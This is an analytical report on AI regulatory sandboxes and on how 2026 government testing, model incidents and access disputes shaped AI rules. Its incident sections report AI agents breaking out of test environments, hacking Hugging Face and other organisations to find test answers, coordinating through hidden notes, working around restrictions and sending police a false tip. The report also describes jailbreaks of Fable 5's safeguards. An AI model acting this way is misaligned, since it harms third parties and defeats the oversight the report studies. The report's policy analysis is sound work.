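Paul and Åm (2025) interviewed three officials at Norway's data protection authority between August and October 2024 for *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*. They also read the exit reports and transcripts of public seminars. The authority had run 16 projects by the end of 2024, most lasting three to six months.

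The officials said they had learned how AI systems use data in practice and what broad legal terms such as fairness and data minimisation require of those systems. In one project, 15 people at a university tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant with access to their emails and documents. If a student wrote to ask for exam adjustments on health grounds, Copilot could read that health information. It could also create sensitive information by assessing how people in a meeting felt. The university decided against full deployment.

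The authority took on some projects because their legality was in doubt. One was PrevBot, a police college's system for detecting adults who groom children in online chatrooms. The authority found no legal basis for training it on live chats. Officials considered such projects especially useful for learning about controversial issues, even though they were less likely to go ahead as planned. A regulator that judged its sandbox by the number of products launched would have a reason to reject such projects.

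The officials said that lessons from the sandbox inform the authority's comments on proposed laws. They also hoped to carry out better inspections, but gave no examples. They were particularly frustrated by the lack of follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one said. After a project on predicting sick leave, the authority recommended giving the welfare agency clearer legal powers to use people's data, but apparently nothing had happened by the time Paul and Åm wrote.

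The work also took staff away from other duties. Each project usually needed half of a manager's time and two other specialists, at an authority that had 68 staff and received more than 4,200 new cases in 2023. One official said the projects meant giving up some enforcement work.

Paul and Åm also describe a conflict of roles. When data protection law stood in the way of a project, the authority sometimes looked for ways to change the law it was supposed to enforce. This resembles the cheerleading that Allen warns about. But the authority also publicly identified serious legal obstacles to PrevBot and other projects, which a captured regulator would probably have avoided.

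Paul and Åm interviewed three officials from the authority that runs a sandbox, who are likely to think well of it, but no participants. The officials had turned away projects as clearly illegal but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge what they counted as clearly illegal. They said that nothing "horrific" had come up in the sandbox so far, partly because most projects were at an early stage. An authority that mostly reviews plans will learn more about how the law applies than about how finished systems fail.

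### Who joins, and what puts firms off

Regulators in other countries often asked the Norwegian officials why anyone would join a sandbox that offered no exemptions and published detailed exit reports. Yet 25 projects applied for the four places in the first round, and 21 applied for the four in the second. Of the 16 projects, 13 had some connection with public services. The officials had not planned this, but large public bodies had the staff and experience to apply. A hospital has less to fear from competitors than a start-up does, so these numbers do not show that commercial firms would accept the same terms.

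The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) looks at why companies join sandboxes. The think tank counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, up from 31 in its 2025 count. The total includes schemes in which AI is only one of several technologies. The report draws on desk research and consultations with officials, companies and other experts, and its summary does not give the number of companies behind each answer.

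Companies want to use sandboxes to test how well their AI performs and whether it suits their business, and to get data and expert advice. Acceptance into a sandbox can also serve as a "badge of honor" with customers and regulators. Deterrents include worries about intellectual property, confidentiality and liability, slow reviews, and too few chances to test in real conditions. Companies also want to know whether other countries will take the results into account.

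Contributors to the CybeRights Center's note had similar concerns. The centre held its workshop in May 2026 and collected written comments from participants and other experts, 18 of whom it names. The contributors warned that firms may stay away if the time, cost and exposure outweigh the benefits, and noted that little solid economic research measures those benefits. They considered failed trials especially valuable because these show which safeguards do not work, but firms have the most reason to withhold those results.

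Two people contributed to both the Datasphere Initiative and CybeRights reports, so the reports are not independent. An EU-funded project that supports AI sandboxes backed the CybeRights workshop. The reports' agreement about what deters firms from sandboxes is credible, but a survey of firms that considered a sandbox and decided against it would be better evidence.

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the law professor Deirdre Ahern groups the EU's difficulties with sandboxes into capacity, coordination and attractiveness to firms. Her study draws on legal analysis and public information about all 27 member states up to June 2025. The AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as product safety, so authorities need a wider range of expertise than a financial regulator does. Like Allen, Ahern sees an advantage in innovation hubs because they can help many more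 firms than a sandbox can.

Ahern fears that national authorities will interpret the AI Act differently and that firms will choose the most convenient sandbox. If firms with weak products all went to the most lenient country, the strictest authorities would see the fewest serious faults. Many firms may not apply anywhere, because they can show compliance by following technical standards and going through the Act's ordinary assessment procedures. Norway's sandbox attracted applicants without relaxing any rules, but it opened before the Act existed and served mainly public bodies.

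### Measuring what a regulator learns

Regulatory learning is harder to measure than funding, but the literature suggests some first steps. Contributors to the CybeRights Center's note want authorities to set criteria for success, including the quality of the knowledge gained, before a sandbox opens. One proposes that every applicant state which regulatory question its project would test. Others want exit reports to list failures, unresolved issues and any guidance that would apply to other products.

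An evaluator could combine these ideas in a before-and-after test. In the earlier example of an email assistant that starts obeying strangers after about forty messages, the officials would write down before the trial how they would test such a product. Suppose they choose ten-message sessions. After the trial, the evaluator gives the exit report to uninvolved colleagues and asks them to design a test for a different email tool. If they choose much longer sessions than a similar group that hasn't read the report, the knowledge has spread beyond the original team. A year or two later, the evaluator checks whether the authority's guidance, inspection checklists or comments on draft laws have changed to match.

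To find out whether the sandbox was worth its cost, the authority would also need to compare it with an alternative. It could pair similar regulatory questions and randomly send one from each pair to the sandbox and the other to an innovation hub. This would directly test Allen's claim that cheaper methods may work as well. Regulators might object because they want to choose the most informative projects themselves, and at four projects a round, collecting enough pairs would take years. Regulators running a popular scheme could also choose among suitable applicants by lottery, which would help show whether taking part improves a firm's funding.

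None of the studies described above measured learning in this way. Paul and Åm came closest by asking officials what they had learned and how they used it, but they did not test the officials' knowledge or compare the sandbox with other ways of learning. The evaluation of the AI Airlock's second round reported on participants' satisfaction and concerns. Counting changes to guidance would be simpler, but regulators change guidance for many reasons, and a trial can also confirm that existing guidance is right. The count would not include such confirmation, although an evaluator could detect it if officials had recorded before the trial how sure they were of the guidance.

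## What the incidents and access disputes of 2026 revealed

When something goes wrong with an AI model, outsiders can check what officials already knew about it, who told them of the problem, and how long that took. Outsiders had several chances to do this between June and October 2026. Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved or from unnamed officials, but most of the dates are well documented.

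### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had filters that sent requests related to hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing security flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version without a licence. Anthropic shut off both for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

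AISI had tested both versions before the release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes its findings. Mythos 5 was about as good at hacking as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated small-company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's testers also attacked Fable's filters, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to carry out a whole one. AISI called these interim results from "a compressed testing window" and was still working on its attack against the filters when Anthropic released the model.

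It is harder to establish what the American centre, CAISI, had tested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company did not name the American agency or give its results. It later said that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, but did not say when. CAISI gave no account of its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that officials had reportedly just told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

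Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next events from unnamed sources on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the company, at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

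Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

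Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those other public models posed.

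The government also had arguments for the order. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Fable and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic restricted to trusted partners. An official who heard about a narrow bypass on Thursday night could not be sure it would stay narrow, especially since AISI was still trying to widen the bypass it had found.

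But the existence of a bypass should not have been news. Two days before Amazon called, Anthropic had published AISI's jailbreak, which also produced help with finding and exploiting flaws. Perhaps the officials who acted had not read about it, or had not thought it serious until Amazon raised the alarm. In either case, the testers' finding had little influence before Amazon called.

The bypass may also have mattered less to the decision than it seemed. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report suggesting that officials may have had the directive ready before Fable's release. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March.

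### What the order said, and what ended it

Commerce's letter gave no finding that a tester could have checked. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for an export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. It did not say which military uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. In a letter of 18 June 2026 from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.

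Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that letters of this kind do not require such a review.

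The timing makes this defence hard to assess. If CAISI finished its evaluation before 9 June, the government knew the risks and let the release go ahead, though it could have changed its mind later. If CAISI started only after Amazon's call, it had less than a day. That is enough time to reproduce a simple jailbreak and try the same prompts on weaker models, which would have shown whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new.

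Access was restored in two stages. The version with fewer filters, Mythos 5, came first, when the Commerce Department allowed it to return for a list of approved organisations on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of a product reaching the wrong people, and found the safeguards appropriate. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model.

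Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI independently tested and approved the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, weak safeguards don't explain the order well, and the main new evidence for lifting it was that the filter blocked one narrow technique.

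Officials also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It could score high on the last, because asking a model to fix flaws in code is an obvious thing to try. People could still reasonably disagree about the total score, and Anthropic is not neutral in designing the scale. But officials who used it would at least have had to compare Fable with weaker models.

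Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the real failure was the lack of any trusted, standard process for checking Amazon's claim. Even if the government was right on the technical question, Rasser writes, it took one company's word over another's. This criticism seems fair on the public evidence. Two governments had tested the model, but outsiders still cannot tell which of their findings, if any, led to the order or ended it.

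### A release for approved customers only

The same Friday that Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, it limited the model to about 20 customers the administration had approved. In this case officials intervened before the release, and no one had reported a flaw. An executive order of 2 June had described a voluntary review of up to 30 days for the most advanced models, but O'Brien notes that the government was still working out the process.

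OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and stayed below the company's own risk threshold. It accepted the limits for a few weeks but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

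Officials could limit who used Sol, but not what OpenAI's own agents did. According to OpenAI, on the day of the announcement, agents in one of its internal evaluations took over a server they were supposed to use only for installing software. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it could continue.

### Agents that attacked outsiders

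OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the software server, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

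Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find answers to their test there. Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. American officials therefore first heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

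Government testing before release would probably not have prevented the incident. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an agreement limited to models planned for release would not have covered it. The administration had reviewed the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only weeks earlier. In the statements O'Brien reports, neither OpenAI nor the White House mentioned unprompted attacks as a reason for that model's limited release.

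OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into the systems of three organisations. They did so during exercises run with Irregular, the private firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra. The models had been told that the test environment was not connected to the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

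Agents run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) began taking unsanctioned actions of their own on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI has since admitted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open access and the disabled filters. In AISI's defence, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment meant to keep them offline, so the Hugging Face incident showed the need for stronger containment more clearly than the risk that a model already allowed online would start deceiving strangers.

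In this case a government knew first, because its body, AISI, was running the test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, notes that AISI promptly brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CAISI, GitHub and the developers. AISI has since required its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It clearly learned from the failure, though mainly about how to test safely.

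Australia's government learned of an incident much later. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists an incident dated 18 June, in which an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, had warned businesses about the breach at Hugging Face, a foreign company, which also involved OpenAI. The government apparently did not yet know about the Medicare incident, which had happened five weeks earlier.

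Journalists sometimes reported incidents before the companies acknowledged them. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) described one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false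 tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

| Event | Had a government tested the model? | Who noticed first | How officials learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5 | Yes, both Britain and the US | AISI found one bypass, Amazon another | From the system card and Amazon's call | Two days after release for Amazon's bypass |
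| Hugging Face breach | Sol: yes. Prototype: no sign of it | Hugging Face | From Hugging Face | Days |
| AISI's July tests | Yes | AISI | By running the test | Three days |
| Medicare portal breach | Unclear | Unclear | Notification in September | About three months |
| False police tip | Unclear | Anthropic | From Anthropic | About two months |
| German wiki takeover | Unclear | OpenAI staff, before the press | Unclear | At least weeks before public confirmation |

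The delays were shortest where the victim had good security staff or the government was running the test. Officials who depended on the developer waited for months. The developers were not necessarily hiding anything, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and Anthropic had to search an enormous number of transcripts to find a few incidents. But OpenAI's employees knew about the wiki, so slow detection cannot explain every delay.

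### Whether tests had shown this behaviour

Developers and testers had already seen the general tendency. In its June system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" while pursuing a user's goals, and that the model's internal signals suggested it knew these actions were transgressive. AISI found in July that all five models it examined sometimes cheated on hacking puzzles. A careful reader of these results would have expected an agent with a hard task and an open network connection to misbehave.

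None of these findings described the specific failure. Knowing that a model is sometimes reckless is not enough for an official to write a rule or for a tester to decide what to monitor. No published test had shown a model inventing identities to pressure a stranger, and AISI said it was surprised by the extent and severity of what its agents did. Anthropic had assessed the model's overall alignment risk as "very low". That assessment concerned catastrophic outcomes, so an attack on a small software project does not contradict it, but someone who read only the summary could easily have been more reassured than the assessment justified.

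More test runs would not necessarily have exposed the problem sooner. If ten of Anthropic's 141,000 runs went wrong, a tester with 1,000 runs would have had about a 7% chance of seeing at least one case. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of only 122 runs. The most likely reason for the difference is that most of Anthropic's runs had no route to the internet, so the models had no opportunity to attack outsiders.

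Many of these incidents also happened during training or testing, with the usual filters off. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. In one sense the tests worked, because they found a dangerous tendency before release, but they found it by accident and harmed third parties in the process. If a government first sees a model a few weeks before release, the developer has already been running it for months, often with fewer restrictions than any customer will have.

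### Seventeen days without British access

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. This raised a different problem, because the developers had been willing to share the models. American officials wanted their own agencies to examine them first. They had some reason to, since a model might reveal a weakness in American systems, and a government would normally want to know about that before a foreign body does, even a friendly one.

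A seventeen-day interruption could take up all the time AISI has to test a model before release. AISI needed only a few hours to find its first jailbreak for Fable, and in November it had just four days to run its hardest hacking test. The public would have lost more than the British government did, since CAISI had largely stopped publishing results on American models. In the dispute over Fable, AISI's were the only detailed public findings from a government tester.

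A British law requiring developers to share their models would only partly solve this. It would strengthen AISI's position against a reluctant company, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American and could then face contradictory demands from two governments. An understanding between the two governments about who tests what, and in which order, would probably help more. Access resumed so soon that officials on both sides seem to have seen some value in British testing, though it may mean only that the American agencies had finished.

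### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking with a developer's staff, who can tell them which results are odd and which questions are worth asking. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

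Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had engaged METR and one other outside group to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, so it accepted some contact, and the dispute is over the limits of that contact. An outsider cannot settle it without knowing what information the three passed on and what they had permission to share.

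Both accounts could be partly true. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and evaluators depend on that too, since developers will not open their systems to people who leak. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, evaluators will learn less even if OpenAI acted properly. No public evidence yet shows whether this has happened. METR could provide some by reporting how readily staff answer its questions in each assessment.

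Like METR, which is not a government body, AISI relies on close work with developers. A written rule about what employees may tell an official tester would protect both the company's secrets and the employees. Without one, a researcher who notices something worrying has to guess how much they can safely say.

### Failures that stay out of sight

These cases all became public because something went wrong, which makes them a poor basis for judging whether testing works. Suppose a year's new models had 100 serious faults, and testers caught 80 of them in time for developers to fix. The public would see only the other 20, all in models that had been tested, and might reasonably conclude that testing is useless. The same 20 would appear if there had been 22 faults and testers had caught two, so people relying on news reports could not tell whether testers had caught 80% of the faults or 9%.

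The cases also do not show which developer is the most careless. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to announce. Hacking incidents are more likely to be discovered than other kinds, because they leave traces on someone else's computer and the victim may call the police. If a chatbot gives poor advice to a thousand worried teenagers, other people may not notice.

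Governments could supply some of the missing evidence without revealing how to attack anything. AISI and CAISI could each publish a yearly count of the serious faults they reported before release, broken down by kind and by whether the developer fixed them. Comparing these counts with the incidents that later became public would give a rough idea of what share of faults testers catch.

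## Where test findings appear in later rules

The people behind the main measures on frontier AI between July 2025 and early December 2026 mostly cited incidents and expert opinion. They seldom mentioned government tests, and then only in general terms. A government tester may also change an official's mind in private, but outsiders can trace a rule to its evidence only if the people behind it say what they relied on.

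### Secret and voluntary measures in Washington

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the American measure most directly about testing. It ordered agencies to create the classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and described the voluntary review of up to 30 days for the most advanced models. It is unclear what evidence prompted the order. Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated small-company network, in April, so a government test may have contributed to the order. But Anthropic had already publicly described the model's skill at finding security flaws, and officials could have acted on that alone.

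*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to release it. The test questions have to stay secret, but a government could publish which results it would consider dangerous, much as an exam board announces a pass mark. Without that information, a hospital or a state regulator cannot tell what passing the government's tests means.

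The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, relies partly on private auditors. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. How much the government learns will depend on whether it can read the audits, and on whether an auditor can at least reveal that a company removed something.

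Officials have attributed only one American decision to a test. A Commerce Department official said the June export order against Fable 5 resulted from an evaluation by CAISI, which the centre has not published.

### California's law for generating evidence

Before California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He asked a group of experts for advice. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

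As passed, the law puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law lets developers set their own thresholds for how capable a model may be and how well its safeguards must hold.

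*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review by 13 writers, explains this design as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence that can inform later rules. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies some means of checking what companies disclose. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

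The checks are the less developed half of this arrangement. The Carnegie review recommends that California strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The second recommendation matters because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents didn't physically hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report the attack to California would have depended on that last category and on how the company judged the risk.

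SB 53 handles redactions better than most access agreements, as far as outsiders can tell. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know something is missing, as they do with METR's redacted reports.

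Some of the people behind the Carnegie review have since moved to AI developers or government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 expert report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the review's advisers, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves suggest that governments and developers draw on the same small pool of experts. They are not evidence of bias, because all three worked on the review before changing jobs.

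### The European code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. It is therefore based on expert opinion and the AI Act, whose general duties it spells out.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A signatory must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each such model, including the risk assessment and why it considers the model safe enough to release. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These overlap heavily with what the safety institutes test. The signatory must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly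 disrupted.

A confidential report to the AI Office can contain details that a developer would leave out of a public summary in California. The EU's approach is therefore more likely to give a regulator usable knowledge, while California's law gives more information to researchers and journalists. In both places, most of the evidence comes from the developer. The EU's code requires independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

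The drafters in Brussels and Sacramento finished before the striking test results of 2026, so they could not have taken them into account. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, and the next revision will better show whether findings get into rules. It could, for example, draw on AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

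### British ministers and compulsory testing

Britain has the fullest public record because MPs have repeatedly asked ministers why testing is voluntary. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get some developers' models before release, although developers had agreed at the 2023 summit to share them. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Labour then won that year's election on a manifesto promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models.

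By early December 2026 Parliament had still not passed such rules, and ministers have defended the voluntary system. When an MP asked the government to assess the effect of compulsory testing, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to AISI's voluntary work with developers, which had covered more than 30 models. In evidence to Parliament in February 2026, the AI minister argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. Asked in April about compulsory independent assessments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government preferred to regulate nearly all AI at the point of use. He added that AISI's job was to gather evidence on the risks to inform government decisions.

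Regulating AI at the point of use means, for instance, that the MHRA deals with AI in medical devices and the FCA with AI in banking. This suits a product like the TORTUS note-taker, whose faults depend on what clinicians do with it. It works less well for a general-purpose model that can attack computer networks, because no single regulator is responsible for it before release. AISI tests such models but cannot act on what it finds.

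The summer's incidents made the government more open to compulsory measures. In a House of Commons letter on 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left compulsory testing possible but did not promise it. In December, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill.

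### The Commons committee's ten gaps

In the first half of 2026, Byrne's Business and Trade Committee began with an inquiry into AI, business and jobs. Ministers gave evidence for its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) on 8 July, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the director of AISI, the government's own testing body, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. It said the meeting was central to gathering evidence for its inquiry. AISI was dealing with its own incident that summer, which may explain the delay. But if a committee of MPs has to wait that long, a regulator with no formal claim on AISI's time might find it equally hard to get answers.

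AISI eventually appeared before the committee on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. Each group could contradict the one before it, which is close to Coglianese and his co-authors' advice that regulators make use of differences between informants.

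The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Two concern what the government can find out before release. Ministers have no statutory power to obtain a model, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Other gaps include no compulsory incident reporting, no evidence of safety before release, and no power to halt a deployment. The committee recommends action on each gap and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

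The committee argues that the government needs access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when official and company assessments differ, and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee these. Official and company tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave conflicting results on whether it stays within its authorised scope, and nobody in government had the power to make OpenAI resolve the difference before customers got the model.

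In its summary, the committee cites incidents to show why action is urgent, including agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. It praises AISI's expertise but cites no test result. The incidents also support the demand for controls on training and internal use, another of the ten gaps, because many happened before release, while developers were testing or training their models.

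Parliament learns about everyday harms from AI from sources other than pre-release testing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes harms from systems already in use, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. AISI's published tests of unreleased models provide little information about any of these. The report also finds that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

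### The institute's letter

AISI's most visible influence on policy so far is a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. In one passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". In the other, they judged that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain".

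Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for good purposes and kept away from bad actors.

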